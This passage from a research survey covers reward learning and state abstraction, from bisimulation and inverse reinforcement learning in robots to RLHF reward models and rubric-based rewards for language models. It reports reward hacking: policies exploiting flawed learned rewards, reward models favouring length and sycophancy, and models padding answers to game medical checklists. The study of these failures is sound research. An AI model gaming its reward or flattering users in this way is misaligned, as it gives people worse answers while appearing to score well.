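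The revised methods nevertheless performed better in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added each method to the algorithm DrQ-v2 and tested it on nine image tasks with plain backgrounds. The original MICo and SimSR each did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven tasks. The revised versions also learn how much weight to give to future differences. Revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks, and revised SimSR beat it on all nine. Distance training can thus reduce performance even when there are no distractors to remove, and the choice of distance affects whether it does.

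### Keeping whatever the agent can control

Even a perfectly trained bisimulation keeps only what the given reward requires. If a robot in an open room learns from a reward for moving east, its representation can leave out the north–south coordinate that a later reward may depend on.

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, maximize empowerment instead of relying on a reward. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The agent practices a set of behaviors, called skills, while another network predicts which skill the agent used from a starting state and a later state. Training favors skills that are easy to identify from their outcomes. To predict the skill accurately, the network has to represent what the skills can change, but it doesn't need to represent unrelated details.

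For a flying robot, such a representation would keep the robot's position, which the robot controls, and the wind, which it cannot control but which changes the effect of its actions. The representation could leave out the color of the sky. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that some policies with maximum empowerment ignore such irrelevant variables, and that the representation does too if both it and the policy avoid unnecessary information.

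A maze experiment added five noise variables to the robot's two coordinates. A linear formula could recover both coordinates almost perfectly from the learned representation. In the maze and in tasks with a four-legged robot and a kitchen, the representation varied roughly 1,000 times as much with the relevant variables as with the noise. Policies that used the frozen representation also earned substantially more reward than policies that used the noisy observations. In a further comparison, bisimulation was sensitive to noise that persists from one step to the next, because its training involves predicting the next representation.

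The drawback of this approach is extra detail. Suppose a robot can open and close ten kitchen cabinets independently, but the reward depends only on the first. Bisimulation needs two groups of states, one with that cabinet open and one with it closed, while a representation of everything the robot can control needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the agent spreads the same amount of data evenly over the groups, each receives 1/512 as many samples, and the estimation error in the bound of Jiang and colleagues becomes more than 22 times larger.

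The method also doesn't always keep every controllable detail. The proof that it does assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that any two states can be reached from some common state in the same number of steps. Suppose chance decides whether a door is locked when the robot arrives. The same actions lead to both outcomes, so a representation based on how the robot reaches each state merges the locked door with the open one. The method also learns a representation of what the agent can do next, which separates these two cases. But Bastankhah and colleagues show that even the two representations together can miss relevant differences when outcomes are random.

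Some of what people want also depends on things that a machine cannot control and that do not affect what it can control. Suppose someone wants a robot to take out the trash only on Tuesdays. The robot cannot change the day, and the day does not affect how the trash can moves, so the representation can leave out the day. If it does, no reward computed from it can express the instruction. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the reward depends only on variables that the agent controls or that affect its control.

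### What a correct reward leaves untested

Every experiment here takes the reward as given, so the reward determines which merges count as errors. In the driving test, the trained encoder placed views of an obstacle on the right close together, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues present this as a success because the type of obstacle is irrelevant to their task. But most people would rather have a car hit a wall than a vehicle with passengers. If the designers shared that preference, the same grouping would be a merging error, even if the encoder completely ignored clouds, shadows and the time of day.

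The usual measurements would not reveal such an error. The agent's score counts points under the given reward, and the denoising factor depends on how the experimenters separate relevant state from noise. An encoder trained on the mistaken reward for walls could do well on both measures without representing coins. Robustness to distractors is therefore evidence of how reliably an agent pursues its reward, but not of whether a learned reward is correct. To test that, researchers need an experiment where the system infers the reward from people and the result can be compared with what those people wanted.

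## Robot and simulation experiments that learn the reward from people

When a robot learns its reward from people, the features it uses to describe a scene limit what it can learn about their wishes. Researchers can check what the robot learned only if they know the true reward, so most of these experiments use simulated people. The researchers write a reward function, generate demonstrations or choices from it, and hide it from the learner. They then train a policy on the learned reward and score the policy with the hidden one.

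### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward that explains them. Amin and colleagues use the maximum-entropy version, which assumes that people choose a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) with a probability that grows with its total reward R:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

This assumption implies that people usually choose well and make worse mistakes less often. If there are only two routes, with rewards of 2 and 1, a person takes the better one with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the demonstrated trajectories are as likely as possible.

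Preference learning instead asks people which of two trajectories is better, and assumes that

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

A lead of 1 in total reward again gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers use the same formula to train reward models for text.

Neither kind of data determines the reward uniquely. Features that always go together, like the coin and the wall, are one reason. A second reason has to do with the dynamics, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding the following term to the reward for every move from s to s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged:

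γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. A learner therefore cannot tell the true reward from its "shaped" versions using demonstrations from an optimal agent.

### Rewards over states and rewards over actions

Shaping is harmless until the dynamics change. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. Going left from the start reaches the goal in three moves, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Going right leads to a dead end, so the robot has to turn back and needs five moves, which is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66. If the shaping potential Φ is the optimal value of each state, the shaped reward for an action is its value minus the best action's value, which is 0 for going left and −0.15 for going right.

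Now suppose someone blocks the left route and opens the right one. A reward stored for each state-action pair still gives 0 for going left, which now means pushing against a wall, and −0.15 for going right. No action scores above 0, so pushing against the wall forever is optimal. With a reward that depends only on the state, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the robot takes the right route.

The state-only reward is coarser in the strict sense, because it merges all pairs of state and action that share a state. Fu and colleagues compared the two levels of detail within one method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains a policy alongside a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. The second network's score has the form

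g + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the learned reward and h can absorb any shaping. In the finer version g depends on the state and the action, and in the coarser version on the state alone. When the true reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, the coarser g recovers the true reward up to a constant, provided that training finds the optimum. They also prove that a reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must be a function of the state alone. Recovering the reward requires that a chain of states connect any two states, where each neighboring pair in the chain can follow from a common state in one step.

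In one test, a simulated robot learned a reward in a maze, and the researchers then moved the wall. In another, a four-legged "ant" learned a reward for running, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. After each change, they trained a new policy on the old reward and scored it (higher is better).

| What the agent carried over | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
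| Reward over states alone | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Imitated policy, with no new training | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| The true reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the coarser reward nearly matched the true one, while the finer reward did no better than copying the old route. The ant learned to crawl on its hind legs under the coarser reward, but reached only 41% of the score achievable with the true reward. An older adversarial method failed both tests with either kind of reward, so dropping the actions from the reward helped only when the algorithm could learn the task at all.

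On four standard tasks without any shift, the coarser reward scored below the finer one every time. The margin was small on three of them, but on a running robot called Half-Cheetah the coarser reward scored 892 against 1,840. A reward over states alone cannot express a preference about actions, such as saving energy. Where people have such preferences, leaving out the action is a merging error. Fu and colleagues' theorems exclude this case because they assume the true reward depends only on the state.

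### Separating the goal from the dynamics

A robot may also face a goal and dynamics that it has seen separately but never together. In *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026), a simulated robot receives demonstrations of running forward with only its front leg working and of walking forward with only its back leg working. It must then walk forward with only its front leg working.

The method uses two encoders. The dynamics encoder learns similar encodings for demonstrated states that share the same dynamics and phase of the task, such as standing or running, even if the goals differ. The goal encoder does the same for states that share a goal, even if the dynamics differ. The reward for a state is the sum of two similarities, one between its dynamics encoding and the demonstrator's average under those dynamics, and one between its goal encoding and the demonstrator's average for that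 goal. Each encoder merges states that the other separates, so neither is coarser than the other. With three kinds of dynamics and four goals, a joint representation has to handle 12 combinations, while the dynamics encoder handles three cases and the goal encoder handles four.

On four simulated robots, the method earned 93–97% of the expert's return on new combinations. A version with a single encoder earned 27–59% on the three robots where the researchers tried it. But the best competing methods, which also do not separate the two factors, reached 89–92%, so a joint representation does not have to perform that badly. The new method's lead over the next best method was larger in simulated feeding, drinking and scratching tasks with obstacles, where it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31%.

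These results depend on a good deal of information given to the learner. The environment provides labels for the dynamics, the goal and the phase, so the researchers have already chosen which distinctions to draw. The learner also sees a fifth of the states from one demonstration of the target task. On Half-Cheetah, the return fell from 95% to 27% of the expert's when Gui and colleagues showed the learner only a twentieth of those states, and to 4% when they showed it none.

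### Accurate predictions and bad behavior

A learned reward can also fail even when the environment stays the same, because training a policy on it takes the agent to unfamiliar states. Tien, He and colleagues studied this with three simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They produced trajectories of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, then used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. The reward models learned from 52,326 of these comparisons.

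| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so poor training of the policies does not explain these failures. In the reaching task, for example, the failed policy earned 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one earned 3.4.

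Irrelevant inputs caused part of the problem. The true reward for reaching depends on the distance from the arm's tip to the target and on the size of the action, but the reward model also received the joint angles and velocities. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the model learned a small bonus for speed. The resulting policy folded the arm and spun it at speeds far outside the data, where the bonus became large. The more of these inputs the researchers removed, the better the policies performed.

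Joint velocity affects where the arm will be next, so it is a causal ancestor of the reward, and a policy needs it to steer. But the reward at any one moment does not depend on it. A reward function can therefore be coarser than the policy trained on it, and in this case it should leave out joint velocity.

In the feeding task, by contrast, the reward model needed more detail. When Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from it, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth while spilling the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With the food visible to the reward model, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. That is well above the 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that results also vary with the setup or by chance. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed this detail, to distinguish a full spoon from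 an empty one.

A reward model can also fail when it uses the right variables. In the main feeding experiment, the model relied on the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. If distances in front of the face are positive, a spoon 10 centimeters in front is worse than one at the mouth under both measures. But a spoon 10 centimeters behind has a signed distance of −10, so the model would rate it better than feeding the patient. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where the two measures agree. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the error was in how the model used a relevant one.

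Noisy preferences made the policies worse even though test accuracy stayed high. The simulated people sometimes chose the worse trajectory, gave less weight to the early part of a trajectory, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, or made a mistake in 10% of cases. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5%. Skipping pairs adds no wrong labels, so in that case the harm must come from the missing comparisons. By a standard measure of distance between reward functions, the rewards learned from noisy choices were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect choices on the training data, but farther from it on the states that the trained agents reached.

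More data, a larger network, perfect preferences and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a successful policy for scratching. A proper scratch requires contact with the itch, movement from the previous point of contact, and limited force. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched. Because this input can be computed from the old ones, it did not let the reward model distinguish any additional states, but it made an existing distinction easier to learn. Counting the states that a representation merges is therefore not enough to predict what a network will learn from it.

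Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the agent near the training data by penalizing it for leaving, but the agent exploited the penalty term and did even worse. Choosing better comparisons is another possible remedy. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds that deliberately include proxies for the goal. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Since good trajectories end with the agent standing at the goal, a learner may mistake still water for the goal. In others, the goal is usually in the same place, or the key to fetch is usually yellow.

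Chen and colleagues' method keeps a range of possible reward functions and picks the trajectory whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty about which is right. It then asks questions to place that trajectory in a sorted list. Placing one among 15 others takes at most four questions and yields 15 comparisons. In a water task with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7 and varied much less between runs. The gains were small when the key's color was the proxy, and every method did poorly when the goal was a door that was usually in the same wall. Each task had five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method can only choose among trajectories already in the dataset, so some of those must distinguish the proxy from the goal.

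### Grouping new objects by their purpose

No comparison among old objects can show directly what a person would want done with a new one. For the robot that packs a bag for an art class, Amin and colleagues leave the learned reward alone and change how the robot describes the new scene, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Their method, GIFT, works as follows:

1. The robot learns a reward from demonstrations with the training objects, by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
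2. The language model receives the demonstrations together with trajectories that the person did not prefer, such as the shortest path in the same scene. It lists three possible intentions that would explain the difference, with the likeliest first.
3. A second prompt turns these into a question about the objects. The prompt's own example is whether something is a fruit.
4. A third prompt matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or labels it a distractor. The robot repeats this step ten times and keeps the most frequent answer.
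5. The robot computes the old reward as if the matched training objects were in the scene. Positions and movements stay as they are.

If the language model matches the clay to the paintbrush, a trajectory that puts the clay in the bag gets the same reward as one that puts the paintbrush there. This matching is a state abstraction, and it can group objects that people would want handled differently. An uncapped jar of paint is also an art supply, so putting it in the bag would probably get the same reward, although few people would want it loose in a bag.

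The researchers tested a simulated arm on four tasks with a pool of more than 50 unseen objects. The two easier tasks were to carry a mug without bringing liquid near things that water could damage, and to sweep paper items away from a spill. The two harder tasks, packing a backpack and filling a drawer, each had two versions with different intentions, such as storing valuables or electronics.

The main measure was how often the reward ranked a trajectory the simulated person preferred above one they did not. GIFT improved on the next best method by about 20% in the two harder tasks and 7% in the two easier ones. The other methods matched objects by the similarity of their images or verbal descriptions, or by prompting the language model without stating the intention.

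Visual and verbal similarity produced both kinds of matching error. A false positive matches an irrelevant object to a training object, as happened with the toothbrush and the broomstick, which resembled the paintbrush in both appearance and description. A false negative labels a relevant object a distractor, as happened with the clay and a tablet with a stylus. Among the valuables, a paper ring was similar to the diamond ring from training, but a laptop and a tablet were not. The language model without an intention mostly made false negatives.

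The visual and verbal methods count two objects as equivalent when their similarity exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold merges more objects, which makes the representation coarser. If the toothbrush has a similarity of 0.8 to the paintbrush and the clay has 0.3, either method packs both at a threshold of 0.2, only the toothbrush at 0.5, and neither at 0.9. No threshold packs the clay alone, because changing the level of detail cannot correct a similarity measure that ranks the objects in the wrong order. Amin and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave these methods the best possible threshold for the test objects, which reduced some errors and increased others.

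They also recreated two of the tasks on a physical arm, where the method favored packing the clay and storing a phone. These tests used only a few objects, and all the experiments assumed accurate verbal labels for everything in the scene.

An appendix gives a bound on how far the matching can distort the reward, assuming that states similar under the intention have similar learned rewards. But the bound compares the new score with the score the old reward would have given the unfamiliar state directly. That direct score may itself be arbitrary, so the bound does not show that the new score is close to what the person wants.

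### Intentions that are too broad or too narrow

The language model may describe intentions at different levels of abstraction, so GIFT's prompts try to limit how generic or specific the descriptions are. They instruct the model to give motivations that are as specific as possible, and they rule out "The human prefers to avoid objects" as too generic. They also instruct it to name categories instead of objects, such as sharp objects near fruit instead of scalpels near peaches. The table applies three levels to the mug task.

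| Inferred intention | Tea above a phone | Coffee above a wooden spoon |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid coffee above laptops | Allowed | Allowed |
| Avoid liquids near water-sensitive things | Avoided | Allowed |
| Avoid objects | Avoided | Avoided |

The narrow version would let the robot ruin a phone, and the broad one would make it take needless detours. Neither error would show up in a training scene where the only liquid is coffee and the only object is a laptop, because all three intentions lead to the same path there.

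These examples are illustrations, and the paper does not report how often either error occurred. The researchers found that the inferred intentions were closer in wording to the true ones than a generic statement such as "the human prefers to move objects" was. A sentence can be close in wording and still be too narrow, so this is weak evidence about the level of abstraction. The method also does not estimate its confidence or decline to answer. The researchers suggest that future versions ask the user.

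### Finding the details that are missing

An earlier system, described in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), already queried the user in some cases. It starts from a method that gives a language model an instruction and keeps only the features of the scene that the model selects as relevant. For "throw away the can", that method may leave out every object on the floor. But a person who is careful with electronics might walk straight over a shirt and around a drill, and not think to mention this preference in the instruction.

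The system looks for pairs of demonstrations that look the same after abstraction but in which the person behaved differently. Such a pair suggests that the abstraction has merged states the person distinguishes. The system then asks the language model which unstated preference would explain the difference, and rebuilds the abstraction to account for that preference. If no explanation stands out, it asks the person.

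The system learns a policy by imitation and does not infer a reward. In nine simulated scenarios it tended to do better than an abstraction based on the instruction alone, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. In a study, 12 people found it less frustrating to state a preference than to edit a list of features, and asking for their preferences gave better policies than guessing them. A real four-legged robot learned to avoid a laptop after seeing a person avoid only a drill. Most of its failures occurred when the vision system could not describe an object properly.

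Sometimes the right features are present but their importance depends on the context. The distance to a stove may matter only when the stove is hot. A reward that gives this distance a fixed weight treats a hot stove and a cold one alike, while learning a separate reward for each context would require more data. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu keep the basic features and learn how the context should adjust each one. The learned adjustments captured the intended effects of context. When context affected only one feature, the rewards were more accurate than those of baselines that learned several tasks together. A simpler preference model came fairly close in that case because the true reward was simple.

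A robot may also lack a feature entirely. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) begin with a short list of features and add to it only when the demonstrations require it. The robot learns a reward using the current list and plans the best trajectory under that reward. A language model compares this trajectory with the person's, proposes a feature that would explain the difference, and writes code to compute that feature. The robot then learns new weights and plans again, and the cycle repeats until its trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

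In three small mazes where the robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or fetch water, it scored 99–100% of the possible total using the final learned rewards after the researchers moved the goal. A robot arm that had to keep coffee away from a laptop scored 90%. The simulations used the true features to compare trajectories and determine when to stop, but a robot in someone's home would not know those features. The researchers suggest that a person could judge instead.

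No matter who judges, the procedure adds a feature only if its absence changes the robot's behavior in the training scenes. In the coin example, a robot whose list contains only the wall would run to the end of the level, just as the person did, so the search would stop before adding the coin to the list.

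## Reward models for language models

Language models learn from comparisons much as the robots that inferred a reward from pairs of trajectories did. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the better answer a higher score. Developers then train another language model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. A robot's designers usually choose which features of a scene the reward can depend on, but a reward model reads the whole text, so any detail of an answer can affect its score.

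### Learning a score from pairs of answers

A reward model usually starts as a trained language model. It converts a prompt x and an answer y into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a final layer computes the score r(x,y) as a weighted sum of those numbers. The Bradley–Terry formula, also used in robot preference learning, predicts which of two answers people will prefer using only the difference between their scores. If one answer scores d higher than the other, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

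The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice. Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.8. It then gives the human choice a probability of 35%, and the loss is 1.04. If an update changes the scores to 1.0 and 0.5, the probability rises to 62% and the loss falls to 0.47.

This loss does not depend on why people chose as they did. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A model that scored all answers equally would have an average loss of 0.69. If it instead scored the longer answer in each pair 0.85 higher, regardless of content, the loss would fall to 0.61. Training therefore pushes the model to use length, even if length never influenced anyone's choice.

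Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, found that a standard reward model's scores were strongly correlated with response length, and were also correlated with tone and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). The direction of such a bias depends on the data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, found that several reward models for mathematics gave longer solutions lower scores.

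Reward models make splitting errors when they give different scores to two answers with the same content because one is wordier. The embedding keeps too much information, and it is hard to decide what to remove. One recent method uses the preference labels to decide, another uses a language model, and a third leaves the decision to the designers.

### Splitting the embedding in two

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, relies on the preference labels. An encoder turns the embedding into two shorter lists, one of 128 numbers for whatever determines quality and one of 512 numbers for everything else. Several mechanisms push information toward the right list:

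- The score is a weighted sum of the first list alone, which the model learns with the usual loss.
- A second scorer tries to predict the preferred answer from the second list. Training adjusts the encoder to make this scorer fail, which removes information about preferences from the second list.
- A decoder reconstructs the original embedding from both lists, so details that leave the first list have to go into the second.
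- A penalty limits how much information each list carries.

After training on one set of mathematics problems, CausalRM picked the correct solution in 85.6% of pairs from five other collections, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. On four unfamiliar dialogue datasets, CausalRM scored 62.3% and the standard model 59.7%. The researchers also planted a shortcut by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred training answers, 20% of the rejected ones, and 30% of all test answers. On held-out dialogue from the original dataset, the standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%.

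But the labels can also mislead the method. When only one answer in a training pair has the planted phrase, that answer is the preferred one about 94% of the time. Because the phrase predicts preferences well, the second scorer should move it out of the second list and into the first, the opposite of what the researchers want. The limits on information may explain why the method resisted the phrase anyway. Without them, accuracy on the same test fell to 46.0%, below chance.

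CausalRM learns from a single set of comparisons, without the varied environments that invariant causal prediction relies on. If a proxy correlates with preferences throughout that set, as the wall does with the coin, the method may keep the proxy and discard the real reason for people's choices.

### Altering one quality at a time

Another option is to create comparisons in which the proxy and the real reason come apart. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome:

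1. A large language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as preferred.
3. The algorithm attaches an unrelated question to pairs of answers and labels each pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so their differences in length or style should not affect the score.
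4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and adds them to the original comparisons.

The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers about chat, safety and reasoning, one version of Crome scored 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for a standard model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. In safety, Crome scored 87.1% and RRM 74.7%. With the Bradley–Terry formula, however, Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions, scoring 65.8% against 69.2%.

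They also tested changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text. Crome did better than the other models on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but much of the sensitivity to irrelevant detail remained, since its accuracy was still about a fifth lower than on the original benchmark.

The language model in the first step determines which qualities count as relevant. If it misses a quality, none of the rewritten pairs train the reward model on it. If it lists thoroughness where people want brevity, the new pairs teach the reward model the wrong preference. With a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, in this role, Crome's accuracy on RewardBench fell to 85.2%, still above RRM's 82.5%.

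Rewriting an answer can also change qualities it was meant to preserve. Srivastava and colleagues tried labeling paraphrases as ties, but warn that a paraphrase may accidentally alter the content. The tie label then trains the reward model to ignore a real difference, which is a merging error. Their theorem on recovering the true qualities assumes perfect rewrites, in which improving a relevant quality never changes an irrelevant one. They acknowledge that real rewrites don't meet this assumption, since making an answer clearer can also change its length.

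### Penalizing a list of shortcuts

Designers who already suspect certain shortcuts can measure them and penalize the reward model for using them. PRISM, a method from Ye and colleagues, counts the characters in each answer, calculates how varied its vocabulary is, and has the language model GPT-4o rate its sycophancy from 0 to 10. It then changes the loss to discourage the reward model from relying on these features.

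One change subtracts up to 0.1 from the preferred answer's lead, and subtracts the most when the two answers are alike on the listed features. This gives slightly more weight to pairs that the shortcuts cannot explain. The other penalizes the squared correlation between the scores and each feature across a batch of answers. For example, a correlation of 0.6 with length adds a penalty of 0.36 times a chosen weight.

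PRISM reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for a standard reward model built on a language model of the same size. Crome also reached 87.8%, but it used a different base model and different data, so the equal scores do not show that the two methods are equally good. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Even with these correlations nearly removed, it chose the better answer in only 46.9% of the hardest comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

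Any shortcut missing from the designers' list can still affect the score. Listing a feature that people value is also harmful, because the penalty then discourages the model from rewarding it. The features that Ye and colleagues extracted included GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, and a reward model whose scores were uncorrelated with helpfulness would be of little use. Even length is sometimes informative, since a complete proof is usually longer than one that skips a step.

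### Broad and specific criteria

Developers can also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another language model check each answer against it. The reward is typically the share of criteria that the answer meets, weighted by importance. Many rubrics are specific to one prompt, whereas a constitution applies the same principles to every prompt.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) contrasts a criterion that requires all relevant clinical facts with one that requires the right dose of acetaminophen for a 50-kilogram person. To apply the broad criterion, the judge must already know which facts are relevant, whereas the specific criterion supplies that knowledge.

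Specific criteria help judges distinguish good answers from bad ones. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared four levels of detail on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Judges either gave a single score without a rubric or used five broad criteria, 37 criteria shared among many questions, or criteria that physicians had written for the particular question. The question-specific criteria worked best. Judges often marked the broader ones as satisfied by both the good and the bad answer, which produced ties. The bad answers came from a model that followed criteria for unrelated questions, so they were probably easier to spot than answers with ordinary mistakes.

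Detail may also make training more efficient. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that an overall judgment dilutes the effect of each criterion. With ten equally weighted criteria, an improvement on one moves the overall judgment only a tenth as far as it would move a judgment of that criterion alone. The paper also points out that a learner who sees only the overall judgment cannot tell which criterion decided it.

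General criteria have the advantage of applying to new domains. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derived criteria from comparisons of ordinary conversations and tested them on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points in chat, 2.6 in mathematics and 2.1 in code, although none of the criteria mentioned mathematics or code. Accuracy did not improve on safety questions that call for an answer instead of a refusal. *Open Rubric System* (2026) similarly found that general criteria were enough for benchmarks with mostly objective standards, while collections of varied, subjective preferences gained most from domain-specific criteria.

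However, specific criteria are harder to write. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that automatically generated rubrics tend to emphasize general qualities such as clarity and miss the knowledge a particular task depends on. Their method therefore has a language model research each question before writing the criteria.

The best level of detail also depends on the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a system that learns to write its own rubrics. The system had to write more precise criteria for small judges, and this led to better policies than training with larger judges, which could apply vague criteria.

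### One question under two kinds of criteria

Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever." A short answer might be, "How old is your baby? A baby under three months with a fever needs medical care right away." A long answer has friendly headings and sections on fluids, clothing, thermometers and medicine, with the same urgent advice in its last line. A third answer is the long one plus advice to give aspirin, which can be dangerous for children.

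One judge rates how helpful each answer is. Another uses a five-item checklist covering urgent care for young babies, fluids, clothing, thermometers and fever medicine.

| Answer | Judged by "helpful" | Judged by the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Short, urgent advice first | May lose points for being short | 1 of 5 |
| Long, urgent advice last | May gain points for its headings and tone | 5 of 5 |
| Long, recommends aspirin | Loses points if the judge notices the danger | 5 of 5 |

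The broad criterion covers the aspirin and the buried advice because it excludes nothing, so headings and tone can also affect the score. Those surface features don't affect the checklist score, but neither does the order of the advice, and aspirin even counts as a fever medicine. A sixth item could rule out aspirin, but the designers would also have to anticipate every other harmful suggestion.

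In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers gave the same message to a language model they had trained on medical checklists. The reply was about 10,900 characters long and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. One required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

### Training against a checklist

The researchers tested whether this failure came from the criteria or from the way the reward combined them. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions, using the same criteria each time but turning them into a reward in different ways. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that practicing clinicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

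| How the criteria became a reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Judge each criterion and add up the results | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Group the criteria, and count a group only if all of it holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Read the whole list and give one score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Adding up separate judgments more than halved appropriateness while coverage rose, because a sum discards distinctions that the criteria draw. Twenty yes-or-no criteria can distinguish about a million kinds of answer, but with equal weights their sum has only 21 possible values. An answer that lacks only the urgent referral gets 19 points, the same as one that lacks only a reminder about fluids. Because of this merging error, a model gains as much reward for meeting an easy criterion as for meeting a difficult one.

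The effect was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Other remedies achieved less. Limiting response length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, and tripling the weight of critical criteria left it at 25.3. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. By contrast, ordinary training on existing answers that had scored well on the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the criteria were useful for selecting answers even though they were a poor target for optimization.

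The judge still read the full checklist when giving a single overall score, so the better result from that score suggests that the criteria can stay specific if the judge considers them together. It does not support using broad criteria like "helpful". None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level.

Training on summed criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, judging the original criteria in groups or as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points. The study does not establish why writing improved.

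Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that omissions from a rubric can cause harm even with a capable judge. They trained a model on medical questions with a judge that agreed with stronger judges on 92% of criteria. The stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

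About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% concerned mistakes or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance led the model to add material. They point out that designers can list facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it could mislead. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends criteria for common or dangerous errors, which would help with the errors designers foresee. Leaving out random criteria during training, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it cannot supply a missing criterion.

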